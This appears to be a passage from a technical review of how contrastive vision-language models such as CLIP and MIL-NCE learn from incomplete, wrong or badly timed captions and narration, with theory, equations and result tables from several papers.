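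The theorem also requires at least one variable that is never wrong, which rules out wholly mismatched pairs. A single such pair in a million would put every variable in $W$, but in the linear theory of random mismatches, such a dataset is practically as good as a clean one. The theorem therefore describes the effects of omission better than those of occasional error.

### What the authors have since withdrawn

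In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Cai and colleagues wrote that "under mild assumptions" multimodal contrastive learning produces representations that "capture exactly the information" about the unaffected variables. They are more cautious in two respects in the current text.

The loss above is a surrogate for InfoNCE. As batches grow, InfoNCE's push term approaches an average over exponentials of distances, whereas the surrogate uses entropy. The two losses may have different best encoders, so the theorem does not strictly apply to CLIP.

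The current version also claims only local recovery, almost surely. Around almost every point, a small change in the kept variables changes the vector, but two widely separated states may share the same vector. Cai and colleagues give a counterexample to global recovery with two kept variables. They treat the first as a distance from the centre of a disc and the second as an angle that goes around the disc several times, then stretch the disc back into a square. The vectors still fill the space evenly and the loss is still zero. But if the second variable is a cat's size on a scale from 0 to 1 and the angle goes around twice, cats of size 0.2 and 0.7 get the same vector.

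This second correction affects what the encoders keep. The proof that they ignore omitted variables still stands for the surrogate loss.

### Experiments with controlled captions

Cai and colleagues tested these predictions with contrastive losses closer to CLIP's. Their first experiment used artificial data with ten semantic variables, five image-specific variables and five text-specific ones. Random invertible networks turned these into "images" and "texts". After training the encoders, they froze them and trained a small network to predict each original variable from the learned vectors. They scored the predictions by R², the share of a variable's variance that the predictions explain.

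In one setting, the text mentioned eight of the ten variables, and two of those eight each received random noise with probability 0.75. These are the scores for the image vectors:

| Semantic variables | Two altered | Six kept | Two omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Correlated with each other | 0.68 and 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.64 and 0.64 |

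The first row matches the theorem almost perfectly. The second shows that an attribute missing from every caption can still be partly predictable from the learned vectors, because it correlates with attributes that the captions mention. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a direct dependence on the omitted variables.

The second experiment used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 real photos of objects such as a coffee cup and a croissant. The photos cover every combination of seven factors: object colour, shape, size, camera height, background colour and two position coordinates. The team treated position as image-specific and wrote captions from templates, starting with colour alone and adding one factor at a time. Classifiers could predict the mentioned factors from the image vectors but did poorly on the omitted ones, even when the encoders had more outputs than necessary.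 When captions mentioned only colour, vectors with two to four entries gave near-perfect colour predictions but revealed little about the other factors.

To test misstatements, the team redrew selected factors at random in 90% of captions. There were four possible shapes, so a redrawn shape was still correct a quarter of the time. Overall, 32.5% of captions gave the right shape, only slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing. The model failed to learn the altered factors. The experiment did not test factors that captions get wrong only occasionally, where the theorem is least plausible.

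The third experiment, on Causal3DIdent, used 80,000 computer-rendered training images in which some factors influence others. An object's colour, for example, depends partly on its position. When captions mentioned only shape, only shape was predictable. When they also gave the horizontal position, colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it. This is unsurprising because the two position coordinates together account for 80% of the variance in colour under the dataset's formula.

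### What web captions leave out

The controlled experiments use captions that always omit the same things. To see what real captions omit, Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million pairs, for 146 concepts in 15 groups. On average, a colour term appeared in 2.16% of captions, an object term in 1.63%, and a term for photo post-processing, such as "sepia" or "bokeh", in 0.0118%. The team then collected up to 200 Flickr photos per concept and tested whether two CLIP models, both trained on LAION-400M, could pick the right concept for each photo from the others in its group. Both models did better on animals and objects than on rarely mentioned groups such as emotions and character traits.

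This fits the theory but does not test it. A term's frequency depends both on how often the concept occurs in photos and on how often captions mention it when it does. "Sepia" would be rare even if every sepia photo had an accurate caption. The groups also differ in difficulty, since telling an elephant from a giraffe is easier than telling a thoughtful person from a bored one. Some samples are small, with 13 to 21 photos per concept in the stereotype group. Cai and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

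Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked at information that is present in most photos. Almost any picture of two objects has one to the left of the other, but people seldom say so. The paper explains this by the conventions of conversation, under which speakers give no more detail than the listener needs. The team searched LAION-2B, a larger web dataset, for words about spatial relations, time, negation and number. They then checked samples by hand to estimate how many of the hits really described the image. They also tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on multiple-choice captions:

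| Information | Share of captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

Across 32 models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs, more computation did not improve spatial or temporal scores and barely improved negation scores. It did improve counting scores, and counts are the only one of these kinds of information that captions mention fairly often. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing text were limiting performance.

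Four skills are a small sample, though, and they differ in more than frequency. The counting photos originally came from OpenCLIP's own training data. On negation, the models score below chance because they tend to ignore the word "not", which is a failure to understand the text rather than the image. Other researchers have proposed another explanation, that the contrastive task is too easy. A batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in "left" and "right", so a model can get a low loss without learning the distinction.

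A further experiment suggests that people could supply the missing information. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 MS-COCO photos under different instructions. With the original MS-COCO instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% contained a temporal relation. When the instructions asked for them, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

### Attributes that captions mention only sometimes

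Most web captions omit attributes irregularly, mentioning a cat's size in one case and its colour in the next. Cai and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed set of omissions, and they leave the irregular case open.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested what happens when captions omit details of the image. They altered handwritten digits in thickness, size, colour and other ways, and gave them captions such as "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". Then they shortened the captions to, say, "1-blue" or "1-large" without changing the images. They also edited the captions of CC12M, a web dataset. They conclude that the model becomes biased towards objects because images contain more information than their captions. The image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention, so it does best by encoding what captions usually contain, mostly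 the object's name.

The linear model of random mismatches suggests, as a rough estimate, that leaving an attribute out of some captions is much less harmful than guessing it. Suppose captions mention size with probability $q$ and otherwise contain nothing about it. The signal for size shrinks to $q$ times its former level. If other noise in the text is negligible, the random fluctuations also shrink, to $\sqrt q$ times their former level, because captions without a size add none. The error therefore grows as $1/\sqrt q$, and $n$ such captions are as useful as $qn$ complete ones. If the remaining captions instead give a random size, the formula for random mismatches applies, and the $n$ captions are only as useful as $q^2n$ complete ones. At $q = 0.1$, omission leaves the equivalent of 10% of the dataset, compared with 1% for random misstatement.

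### Can omission be useful?

Captions that omit details can help a model cope with distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use. For example, a model that recognises cars partly by their colour may fail on pencil sketches. Cai and colleagues show that if captions omit or alter exactly those variables whose distribution will change, the best encoders for their surrogate loss depend only on the stable ones. In their simulation, they distorted two of the ten variables at test time, and a classifier did better if the training text had omitted those two. This was an easy case because the team had derived the correct answers from five other variables.

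Evidence from real images comes from an earlier paper by members of the same group. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, wrote prompts such as "a realistic painting of a large red car" and made copies without the size, colour, image type or art style. They trained a small network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder to give both versions similar vectors, then applied the same network to CLIP's image vectors. As a comparison, they trained a similar network on synthetic images that they had cropped and recoloured. These are the average zero-shot accuracies on four datasets that mix different kinds of images:

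| Prompt | CLIP | Image edits | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a [class]" | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Class name only | 77.4% | 76.1% | 79.9% |
| Random noise and class name | 70.4% | 69.9% | 76.1% |

CLAP helped on every dataset, but with the best prompt it added less than one percentage point. Much of its benefit is that results depend less on the wording of the prompt. The experiment also differs from omission in pretraining. CLAP compares each prompt with a shortened copy, which directly teaches the network to ignore the deleted words. Its prompts also combine every class with every colour equally often, so colour doesn't help predict the class, whereas web photos are less balanced.

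That imbalance is the main difficulty for the argument. If nearly all training photos captioned "tree" show green leaves, the image encoder can still use green pixels to predict the word "tree" after "green" is deleted from the captions. Cai and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming encoders that match every pair perfectly and unlimited data in which every combination of attributes occurs, including leafless trees.

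Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analyse such shortcuts with linear encoders. In one of their models, there are $2m$ classes. Every training photo of the class "tree" is green, but trees without green leaves appear in the background of other photos, such as those of wolves. Captions always mention the class and mention each other feature with probability $\pi$. Green has strength $\alpha$ relative to the tree's own features, and background features have strength $\beta$. An image's similarity to the prompt "tree" then gives these weights to the two kinds of evidence:

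$$\text{tree features: } \frac{1+(m-1)\beta^2\pi}{m}, \qquad \text{green: } \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

The weight on green does not depend on $\pi$. It comes from green appearing in images whose captions say "tree", so deleting every mention of green from the captions would leave it unchanged. The weight on the tree's own features grows with $\pi$, because captions that mention leafless trees behind wolves help to separate trees from greenness.

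Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy under shift is 100% if $\pi$ is above a threshold and at most 50% if it is below. With 202 classes, $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.44. In this model, omitting the unstable attribute from captions does not help, while leaving out other details can reduce accuracy under shift to 50% or less.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In one, a model had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high ones a red background, while the test backgrounds were random. Accuracy was much worse when the simulated captions were less specific about the digit, but it hardly changed when they left out the exact shade of the background. However, the captions always distinguished blue from red, so the experiment did not test captions that omit colour altogether.

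In another experiment, the team replaced the captions of MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions with class labels, which removed both stable and unstable details. This made the trained models less robust on six altered versions of ImageNet. A direct test of the claim would be to train CLIP from scratch on captions with only the unstable attributes deleted, but none of these experiments did that.

Caption wording may also matter less for robustness than either side assumes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images. On this account, captions help indirectly, because they allow training on varied images without class labels. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues the opposing case and notes that models are difficult to compare because they differ in data,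 loss and filtering at the same time.

Even if targeted omission works, people who write web captions leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant to them, not what will change between training and use. An attribute that is a nuisance for one task can also be essential for another. A model that ignores colour may recognise sketches of cars better, but it cannot find a photo of a red car. For general pretraining, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend broader and more consistent captions. A small network like CLAP's can still suppress an attribute that later turns out to be a nuisance, but information the encoder never learned is hard to restore.

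### Where the label-noise view fits

Occasional misstatements fit the label-noise view if we treat each attribute separately. For example, if 95% of the captions that mention a cat's colour get it right, colour has a clean fraction of 0.95. Judging the whole pair as clean or noisy is cruder, because discarding a photo of a black cat whose caption calls it red also discards a correct description of the cat's shape.

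A caption that only omits something contains no error to detect, and discarding a photo captioned "a cat" would not help the model learn about size. Even a dataset with a clean fraction of 1 could have no captions that mention size. If some captions mention an attribute, selecting pairs can raise their share of the dataset. If none do, the information has to come from new text or another source of supervision.

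## Narrated video: letting a clip choose among nearby sentences

When a clip's own subtitle does not describe it, a subtitle from a few seconds earlier or later often does. A woodworker may say "now sand it down to the bare wood" and then chat about the weather while sanding.

Miech and colleagues used this in MIL-NCE, a contrastive loss that compares a clip with several nearby sentences at once. MIL stands for multiple-instance learning, in which each training example comes with a bag of candidates. At least one candidate should be correct, but the data do not show which. NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation, the older method behind InfoNCE.

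### How the loss treats a bag of sentences

Miech and colleagues take the HowTo100M video segment for a subtitle line, lengthen it to five seconds if shorter, and cut a random 3.2-second clip from it (32 frames at ten per second). The line, limited to 16 words, is the first candidate, and the lines nearest to it in time make up the rest of the bag. Since lines average four seconds, a bag of five covers about 20 seconds of continuous speech.

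The encoders turn the clip and each sentence into vectors, and the dot product of the clip and sentence $k$ is the score $s_k$. Ordinary NCE compares the exponentiated score of the clip's own line with those of the negatives. MIL-NCE replaces that single score with the sum over the bag:

$$L = -\log\frac{P}{P+N}, \qquad P=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{bag}} e^{s_k}, \qquad N=\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{negatives}} e^{s_n}$$

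The negatives come from the rest of the batch and pair the clip with other sentences and the sentence with other clips. If the bag contains only one sentence, the formula is the ordinary loss.

One high-scoring sentence is enough to make $P$ large, so the loss can be low even if the other candidates are irrelevant. The derivative shows how the pull on the bag divides among its sentences:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{P}\cdot\frac{N}{P+N}$$

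The factor $N/(P+N)$ is the total pull, which shrinks as the bag's scores rise above those of the negatives. The factor $e^{s_k}/P$ is the share that goes to sentence $k$. Suppose the sanding clip has five candidates with exponentiated scores of 1, 1, 8, 1 and 1, and the negatives add up to 20. Then $P$ is 12 and the loss is −log(12/32), or 0.98. The total pull is 20/32, and two thirds of it goes to the good sentence:

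| Candidate | Exponentiated score | Pull, MIL-NCE | Pull, ordinary NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it looks like rain again" (spoken over the clip) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "my dad gave me this bench" | 1 | 0.05 | – |
| "now sand it down to the bare wood" | 8 | 0.42 | – |
| "so anyway" | 1 | 0.05 | – |
| "let me know in the comments" | 1 | 0.05 | – |

Ordinary NCE uses only the remark about the rain as its positive. Its loss is −log(1/21), or 3.04, and it pulls the sanding clip towards that remark with a strength of 0.95. MIL-NCE still pulls the clip towards the four irrelevant sentences, but with a combined strength of only 0.21.

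### What the extra sentences added

To choose the size of the bag, Miech and colleagues trained smaller models and tested each on several datasets. YouCook2, which contains cooking videos, and MSR-VTT, which contains videos of all kinds, test retrieval of video clips from written descriptions. HMDB-51 and UCF-101 test whether a classifier can recognise human actions from the video encoder's output.

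| Sentences in the bag | YouCook2 R@10 | MSR-VTT R@10 | HMDB-51 accuracy | UCF-101 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 55.4 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 56.7 | 80.4 |
| 9 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| 17 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 54.8 | 78.5 |
| 33 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 77.9 |

Bags of three to five sentences give the best results. A bag of 33 extends about a minute in each direction, and on YouCook2 it did worse than the single subtitle. The derivative suggests that the extra sentences dilute the good one's influence. If 32 irrelevant sentences, each with a score of 1, surround the good one, its share of the pull falls from two thirds to one fifth.

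A larger bag also gives the model more text, which might help regardless of how the loss treats it. Miech and colleagues therefore compared the sum with three other ways of using five candidates. The first joins them into one long caption, the second keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, and the third, called attention, averages the scores using a separate set of learned weights and then exponentiates the result. The comparison included CrossTask, where a model has to find when each step of a task takes place.

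| Treatment of candidates | YouCook2 R@10 | MSR-VTT R@10 | CrossTask recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip's own subtitle only | 29.1 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Five joined into one caption | 31.9 | 30.8 | 35.2 |
| Highest-scoring candidate | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Attention | 32.4 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Sum (MIL-NCE) | 35.0 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Simply joining the sentences gave nearly half of the improvement on YouCook2 and most of it on MSR-VTT, so much of the benefit comes from just having the neighbouring text. The sum still did better than joining on both retrieval tests and both action tests.

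It did not help on CrossTask, where the model with a single subtitle scored highest. A plausible reason is that a bag can include a sentence about the next step, spoken ten seconds later, and the loss does not penalise matching that sentence with the current clip. This does little harm if the goal is to learn what sanding looks like, but it does not help a model find when the sanding begins.

The 1.4-point gap may also be chance, since each figure seems to come from one training run. Elsewhere in the paper, changing the number of negatives moved the CrossTask score by up to 3.4 points. The paper also gives two MSR-VTT scores, 27.0 and 29.0, for what appears to be the same single-subtitle model. The rise on YouCook2 from 29.1 to 35.0 is large enough to take seriously.

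The method also needs little extra computation, because the video encoder does most of the computing and processes the same clip whatever the size of the bag. The text encoder is tiny. It looks up a fixed vector for each word, transforms each vector separately and takes the maximum of each entry over all the words. Larger language models did worse in the same set-up. A Transformer reached 26.7 on YouCook2, and replacing the word vectors with those of BERT, a pretrained language model, gave 19.0. Miech and colleagues think that spotting the main keywords is mostly enough for this task.

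### Retrieval without labelled video

Miech and colleagues trained their final model on 64 processors instead of four, with correspondingly larger batches, and tested it zero-shot. On YouCook2, the correct clip was among the first ten results for 51.2% of descriptions, and its median rank was 10 out of about 3,350. The earlier model from the HowTo100M paper had reached 24.8%, or 35.3% after further training on YouCook2. That model also relied on encoders trained on labelled images and videos, whereas the new one learned from narrated video alone. On MSR-VTT the improvement was smaller, from 29.6% to 32.4%.

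In 2019 these results were evidence that raw narration could replace hand labelling for some purposes. They are less informative about the value of the bag of candidate sentences. The small model with five candidates had an R@10 of 35.0 on YouCook2. Training the same architecture at full scale raised this to 42.0, and a different video encoder raised it to 51.2. Scale and architecture together added about 16 points, compared with 6 from the extra sentences.

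### Do the assumptions hold?

Miech and colleagues justify the sum by assuming that the candidates are mutually exclusive, because the probability that one of several exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. But two sentences can both describe a clip, and presenters often repeat themselves. The assumption holds only in the literal sense that pairing a clip with a different sentence makes a different pair.

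This is fairly harmless. If two candidates in the sanding example score 8, each receives a pull of 0.22, and together they receive about as much as the one good sentence did before. The loss does not push either away, but it pulls less on the second description once the first fits well, so the model may learn less from the second.

A bag without any match is a more serious problem, because the loss cannot reject all the candidates. If all five score 1 and the negatives still add up to 20, the five wrong sentences share a total pull of 0.8, not much less than the 0.95 that ordinary NCE would apply to one wrong sentence.

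About half of the subtitles match their clips by the HowTo100M team's loose criterion. If each of the five sentences in a bag independently had a 50% chance of matching, only about 3% of bags would have no match. Under the stricter criterion of Han and colleagues, 15% of sentences were well aligned, and the same calculation leaves 44% of bags without a match. The real figure under that criterion is probably higher, because irrelevant remarks cluster and neighbouring sentences are less likely to fit a clip than its own sentence.

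The selection is also somewhat circular, because each sentence's share of the pull depends on the model's own scores, which mean nothing at the start of training. All five candidates score about the same at that point, so MIL-NCE trains on all of them equally. If the remark about the rain started with a score of 8, it would get the pull of 0.42 and the useful sentence only 0.05.

Such random errors should mostly cancel out across millions of clips, as random mismatches do in ordinary contrastive training. A remark about the weather fits the sanding clip no better than thousands of other clips, so its appearances as a negative also push its score down. Neither mechanism protects against systematic errors, such as presenters usually saying "preheat the oven" while kneading dough.

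Most negatives make this worse because they come from videos about other tasks. The model can distinguish a pizza clip from car repair clips by topic alone, so any sentence from the pizza video is enough. For example, a sentence about the sauce can lower the loss for a clip of the dough.

The evidence on self-selection is indirect. Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate, which relies even more on early scores, did worse than the sum on all five tests. Miech and colleagues show examples of sensible selections but do not count how often the favoured sentence is right. They also did not try starting with the single subtitle and adding the neighbours later, which would show how much the early choices matter.

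### Bags of generated text

The same loss works with candidates from other sources. Lin, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023), in *MAtch, eXpand and Improve*, used it to adapt CLIP, which was trained on still images, to recognise actions in video. Their method, MAXI, starts with about 240,000 videos from the Kinetics-400 dataset, without their labels, and a list of the dataset's 400 actions. CLIP picks the action name that best fits each video. The language model GPT-3 then generates related phrases, and BLIP, an image-captioning model, describes individual frames. The bag contains the action name and the verbs from these phrases and descriptions.

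MAXI also changes the numerator of the loss. If CLIP chose the same action name for two videos in a batch, each video's bag counts as a set of candidates for the other. This avoids pushing a video of someone juggling away from the text of another juggling video. The team compared several losses by zero-shot accuracy on three action datasets:

| Training method | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-600 |
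|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 69.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 |
| One random text from the bag | 77.3 | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Highest-scoring text | 77.2 | 49.9 | 70.7 |
| Sum over the video's own bag | 77.0 | 50.5 | 70.1 |
| Sum including bags with the same action name | 77.9 | 51.1 | 71.2 |

Fine-tuning on the bags, in any form, produced nearly all of the improvement. On average, summing over a video's own bag beat drawing one text at random only on HMDB-51, by half a point. The shared action names made slightly more difference, but even that difference is about the size of the variation between test splits.

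This differs from the clear gain on YouCook2 because the bags are of a different kind. Multiple-instance learning helps only if the candidates in a bag are not all wrong at once. Neighbouring sentences in a narration can be wrong for separate reasons, so a bad subtitle may have a good neighbour. In MAXI, CLIP assigned the wrong action name to 40% of the videos, and the GPT-3 phrases elaborate on that name. If CLIP labels a juggling video as bowling, most of the bag is about bowling.

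Discarding the whole bag for the 10% of videos with the least confident match raised HMDB-51 accuracy from 51.1% to 52.2%. Keeping only the most confident 30% lowered it to 47.7% because too little data remained, even though nearly 90% of the action names in those bags were correct.

### Temporal Alignment Networks

MIL-NCE tolerates bad timing without correcting it. Han and colleagues tried to learn when each sentence applies. Their Temporal Alignment Network (TAN) takes 64 seconds of video and all the sentences spoken in that time. It scores every sentence against every second, and separately estimates whether each sentence is alignable, meaning that it matches something on screen at some point.

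They tested it on their 80 hand-annotated videos, which averaged 61 sentences each, 17 of which matched the picture. That makes about 4,900 sentences in all. The paper's total of 49,000 must be a mistake, because ten hours of video would then contain more than one sentence per second.

Training uses no hand annotation. In the first stage, TAN learns from the subtitle times, with a loss that sums over all the seconds during which a sentence is spoken. Its layers process video and text together, so its representation of a sentence can depend on the rest of the narration. A second network learns the same task but processes the video on its own and compares it with the text only at the end.

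In the second stage, the two networks correct the timing for each other:

1. Each network slides a window the length of the original subtitle along the video and picks the position with the highest average similarity to the sentence.
2. If the two windows overlap, their union becomes the sentence's new time. This happens for about 30% of sentences, and the others keep their subtitle times.
3. The method ranks the sentences by their similarity to the video at these times. It treats the top half as alignable and trains the matching loss on those alone.

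When the networks learn from timing labels they produce themselves, they can converge on a useless solution, such as assigning every sentence to the same fixed moment. Han and colleagues prevent this by computing the new times with a slowly changing average of the networks' past weights. MIL-NCE is less prone to this failure because its candidate sentences are always close to the clip in time.

The table shows how often each model's best match for an alignable sentence fell in the correct part of the video. It also gives the probability that an alignable sentence scores higher than an unalignable one, where guessing would give 50%.

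| Model | Placed correctly | Alignable ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.8% | 71.7% |
| MIL-NCE | 31.3% | 73.1% |
| TAN, subtitle times only | 45.8% | 73.0% |
| TAN, corrected times, top half kept | 49.4% | 82.4% |
| TAN, corrected times, top quarter kept | 42.5% | 79.7% |

Most of the improvement in placement came before any timing had been corrected. TAN starts from the trained MIL-NCE model's video and word features, so its gain over that model, from 31.3% to 45.8%, comes mainly from using a minute of video and narration instead of a few seconds. Shortening the input to 32 seconds cut the final score to 41.1%. The corrected times added 3.6 points and helped more with recognising sentences that match nothing in the video.

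Keeping the top quarter of sentences did worse than keeping half, even though only 28% of the sentences in the annotated videos were alignable. Han and colleagues suspect that a quarter of the data is too uniform to learn from. Errors in the ranking may also contribute, because the sentences that the networks rank in the top quarter are not exactly the ones that are alignable.

Better timing also helped retrieval. On YouCook2, the second network ranked the correct clip first for 16.8% of descriptions after the first stage and 20.1% after the second, compared with 15.1% for MIL-NCE. Han and colleagues also used TAN to re-time HowTo100M, then trained the original MIL-NCE encoders on the re-timed data for ten more epochs. Linear probes for action recognition improved by 1.1 points on UCF-101, 1.5 on HMDB-51 and 0.5 on Kinetics-400. These small gains may come partly from the extra training, since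 the comparison did not include ten more epochs with the old times. Accurate timing seems to matter much less for recognising actions than for finding them.

### Norton and the matching of whole videos

TAN has to process a long video in one piece, and the compute its attention layers need grows with the square of the video's length. Encoding short clips separately and then matching captions to them takes less compute. The usual matching method, dynamic time warping, finds the best alignment that keeps both sequences in order, but narration often doesn't follow the order of the actions. For example, a cook who says "we'll whisk these in a moment, but first crack two eggs" mentions the whisking first but does it second.

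Norton, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-granularity Correspondence Learning from Long-term Noisy Videos*, drops the rule about order. It uses optimal transport, a method for distributing a fixed quantity among destinations at the lowest cost or, as here, for the highest total similarity. Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| | "we'll whisk these in a moment" | "but first crack two eggs" | "my grandmother loved this" |
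|---|---|---|---|
| cracking eggs | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| whisking | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| pouring into a pan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The subtitle times follow the diagonal, whose average similarity is 0.17. Dynamic time warping can use one of the two matches of 0.6 but not both, because that would require going back. Optimal transport can take both, and its average is 0.43. In general, for $n$ clips and $m$ captions with similarities $S_{ab}$, it looks for the weights $Q_{ab}$ that solve

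$$\max_{Q\ge 0}\ \sum_{a,b} Q_{ab}S_{ab} + \varepsilon H(Q), \qquad \sum_b Q_{ab} = \frac1n, \qquad \sum_a Q_{ab} = \frac1m$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ spreads the weights out a little, so a clip can share its weight among several captions. It also lets Norton solve the problem quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn, which it does 50 times.

The constraints require every clip and caption to be matched, so in the example the pouring clip is matched with the remark about the grandmother. Norton therefore adds an extra row and column, called a prompt bucket, in which every cell has the same value. If that value is 0.3 in the example, the pouring clip and the remark both go into the bucket, and Norton drops them from the comparison. In training, Norton sets the value so that 30% of the original clip-caption pairs score below it. The bucket lets Norton leave clips and captions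 unmatched, which MIL-NCE can't do.

Norton also handles captions when the clip shows only part of what they describe. To compare a clip with a caption, it takes a soft maximum over the words for each frame and a soft maximum over the frames for each word, then averages the results. In one of the paper's examples, the caption mentions putting sugar on top, which the clip shows, and watching the glaze, which it does not. The soft maximum gives more weight to the words about sugar.

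The weighted similarity $\sum Q_{ab}S_{ab}$ is the score for a whole video paired with a whole narration, and a contrastive loss trains the encoders to give the correct narration a higher score than others. A second loss, on single clips, uses optimal transport to soften their targets within the batch.

The largest gains came in finding a full cooking video from the descriptions of all its steps. The score is how often the correct YouCook2 video came first when videos and descriptions were compared using dynamic time warping. VideoCLIP is an earlier model trained on clips and overlapping subtitles, and TempCLR adds training with dynamic time warping.

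| Model | Single clip | Whole video, described parts only | Whole video, all footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP | 22.7% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| TempCLR | 23.3% | 83.5% | 70.4% |
| Norton | 24.2% | 88.7% | 76.1% |

Norton starts from VideoCLIP's weights, but longer training cannot explain the difference, because further training with the ordinary clip loss only raised the 56.0% to 56.7%. Adding basic optimal transport and the softened clip targets raised it to 84.2%, and the soft maximum raised it to 88.4%. The bucket added only 0.3 points on the described parts and 0.9 on the full footage, so rejecting irrelevant sentences mattered less than matching the relevant ones flexibly.

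The table overstates Norton's advantage over VideoCLIP, though, because VideoCLIP never learned to match sequences in order. If each description is instead matched to its closest clip and the video with the most matches is chosen, VideoCLIP reaches 73.6% on the full footage. When each model uses the comparison method that suits it best, Norton leads by 2.5 points in this more realistic test.

On Han and colleagues' annotated videos, Norton placed 46.9% of the sentences correctly. Under the same test conditions, MIL-NCE placed 34.2%, TAN 41.1% and VideoCLIP 44.4%, while a version of TAN with twice as much video reached 49.2%. VideoCLIP did this well without any mechanism for correcting times. It trains on clips of 3 to 16 seconds, centred on a moment within the subtitle, and longer clips may be enough to catch an action that comes slightly early or late.

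Norton's extra training took about one day on a single A100 GPU. An epoch took 146 minutes, compared with 87 for the ordinary clip loss. The extra time is well worth it for someone who needs to search long videos, but for single clips the improvement over VideoCLIP is only 1.5 points.

### Narration in later models

Researchers continued to use MIL-NCE where text and picture were only loosely synchronized. Alayrac, Recasens and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised MultiModal Versatile Networks*, trained one model on the pictures, sounds and narration of videos. They used MIL-NCE to match pictures with narration but ordinary NCE to match pictures with sound, since a piano is heard as it is played. TAN, VideoCLIP and Norton all use video features from the original MIL-NCE model, so their better scores partly build on it.

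Other kinds of text need other losses. *REVEAL* (2025) extracts relations from a video's caption, such as who does what to which object. It matches each relation to a different part of the video representation, because a single well-matched relation could satisfy MIL-NCE. For video from head-mounted cameras, *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) uses the EgoNCE loss, which treats narrations that share a noun and a verb as additional matches, and narrations from other moments of the same video as hard negatives.

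MIL-NCE treats neighbouring sentences as possible matches, while EgoNCE does almost the opposite and uses them as negatives. This forces the model to distinguish between moments of the same task, but it makes sense only if the narrations are accurately timed. In a cooking video whose presenter explains each step before doing it, EgoNCE would push the correct description away from the clip.

*InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a cooking clip and ten captions that differed only in the action, such as whisking eggs or cracking them. MIL-NCE chose the correct caption 7.2% of the time, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. VideoPrism, a much newer model, reached 18.2%. As with "left" and "right" in web captions, the negatives in ordinary training are probably too easy to teach the distinction, since a model can usually reject them just by recognising the eggs.

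When Yang and colleagues trained the old MIL-NCE model further on cleaned narration, with altered captions as negatives, its score rose to 32.4%. Part of this gain probably comes from practice on the type of caption used in the test. Another model reached 45.1% accuracy when trained with the full set of altered captions, but 28.1% when the only altered captions were ones with the steps in the wrong order.

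The same training did not help MIL-NCE with the order of steps, because its text encoder ignores word order. "Crack the egg and then whisk it" and "whisk it and then crack the egg" get the same vector, so their scores tie. On a test with three or four options, where guessing would give at least 25%, MIL-NCE scored 5.1% before the training and 6.1% after. The test presumably counted ties as errors, since these scores are so far below chance.

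Yang and colleagues' method first uses a language model to remove subtitles that describe no cooking action and to extract short verb phrases, such as "crack egg", from the rest. Training then matches the sequence of phrases to the video with a soft form of dynamic time warping. This matching assumes that people describe actions in the order they perform them, an assumption that Han and colleagues had rejected for HowTo100M. Adding the matching and a new video module to training on altered captions raised accuracy on the order of steps from 37.2% to 40.2%, but lowered accuracy on the choice of action from 40.7% to 38.7%.

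Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DenseStep2M*, go further and replace HowTo100M's subtitles with 1.9 million timed steps written by large models. The dataset covers about 99,000 videos, selected for being at least 75% instruction and having speech that matched the picture. One model proposes steps from the video and transcript. A language model then revises the steps and their times from the full transcript alone. Ge and colleagues found that the visual model's times were often less accurate than times based on text. The new alignment therefore still depends partly on the speech that made the original one unreliable, although the language model can use phrases such as "in a moment" to correct the times.

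Some recent work does not try to correct the timing. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) trains models on recordings from cameras worn by small children. It pairs each utterance with up to 16 frames from the 4.27 seconds after the speaker begins, and notes earlier evidence that imperfect timing was good enough for learning which words go with which objects. This agrees with the small effect of re-timing on action recognition. A ball may stay in view for several seconds, whereas throwing it takes only a moment.

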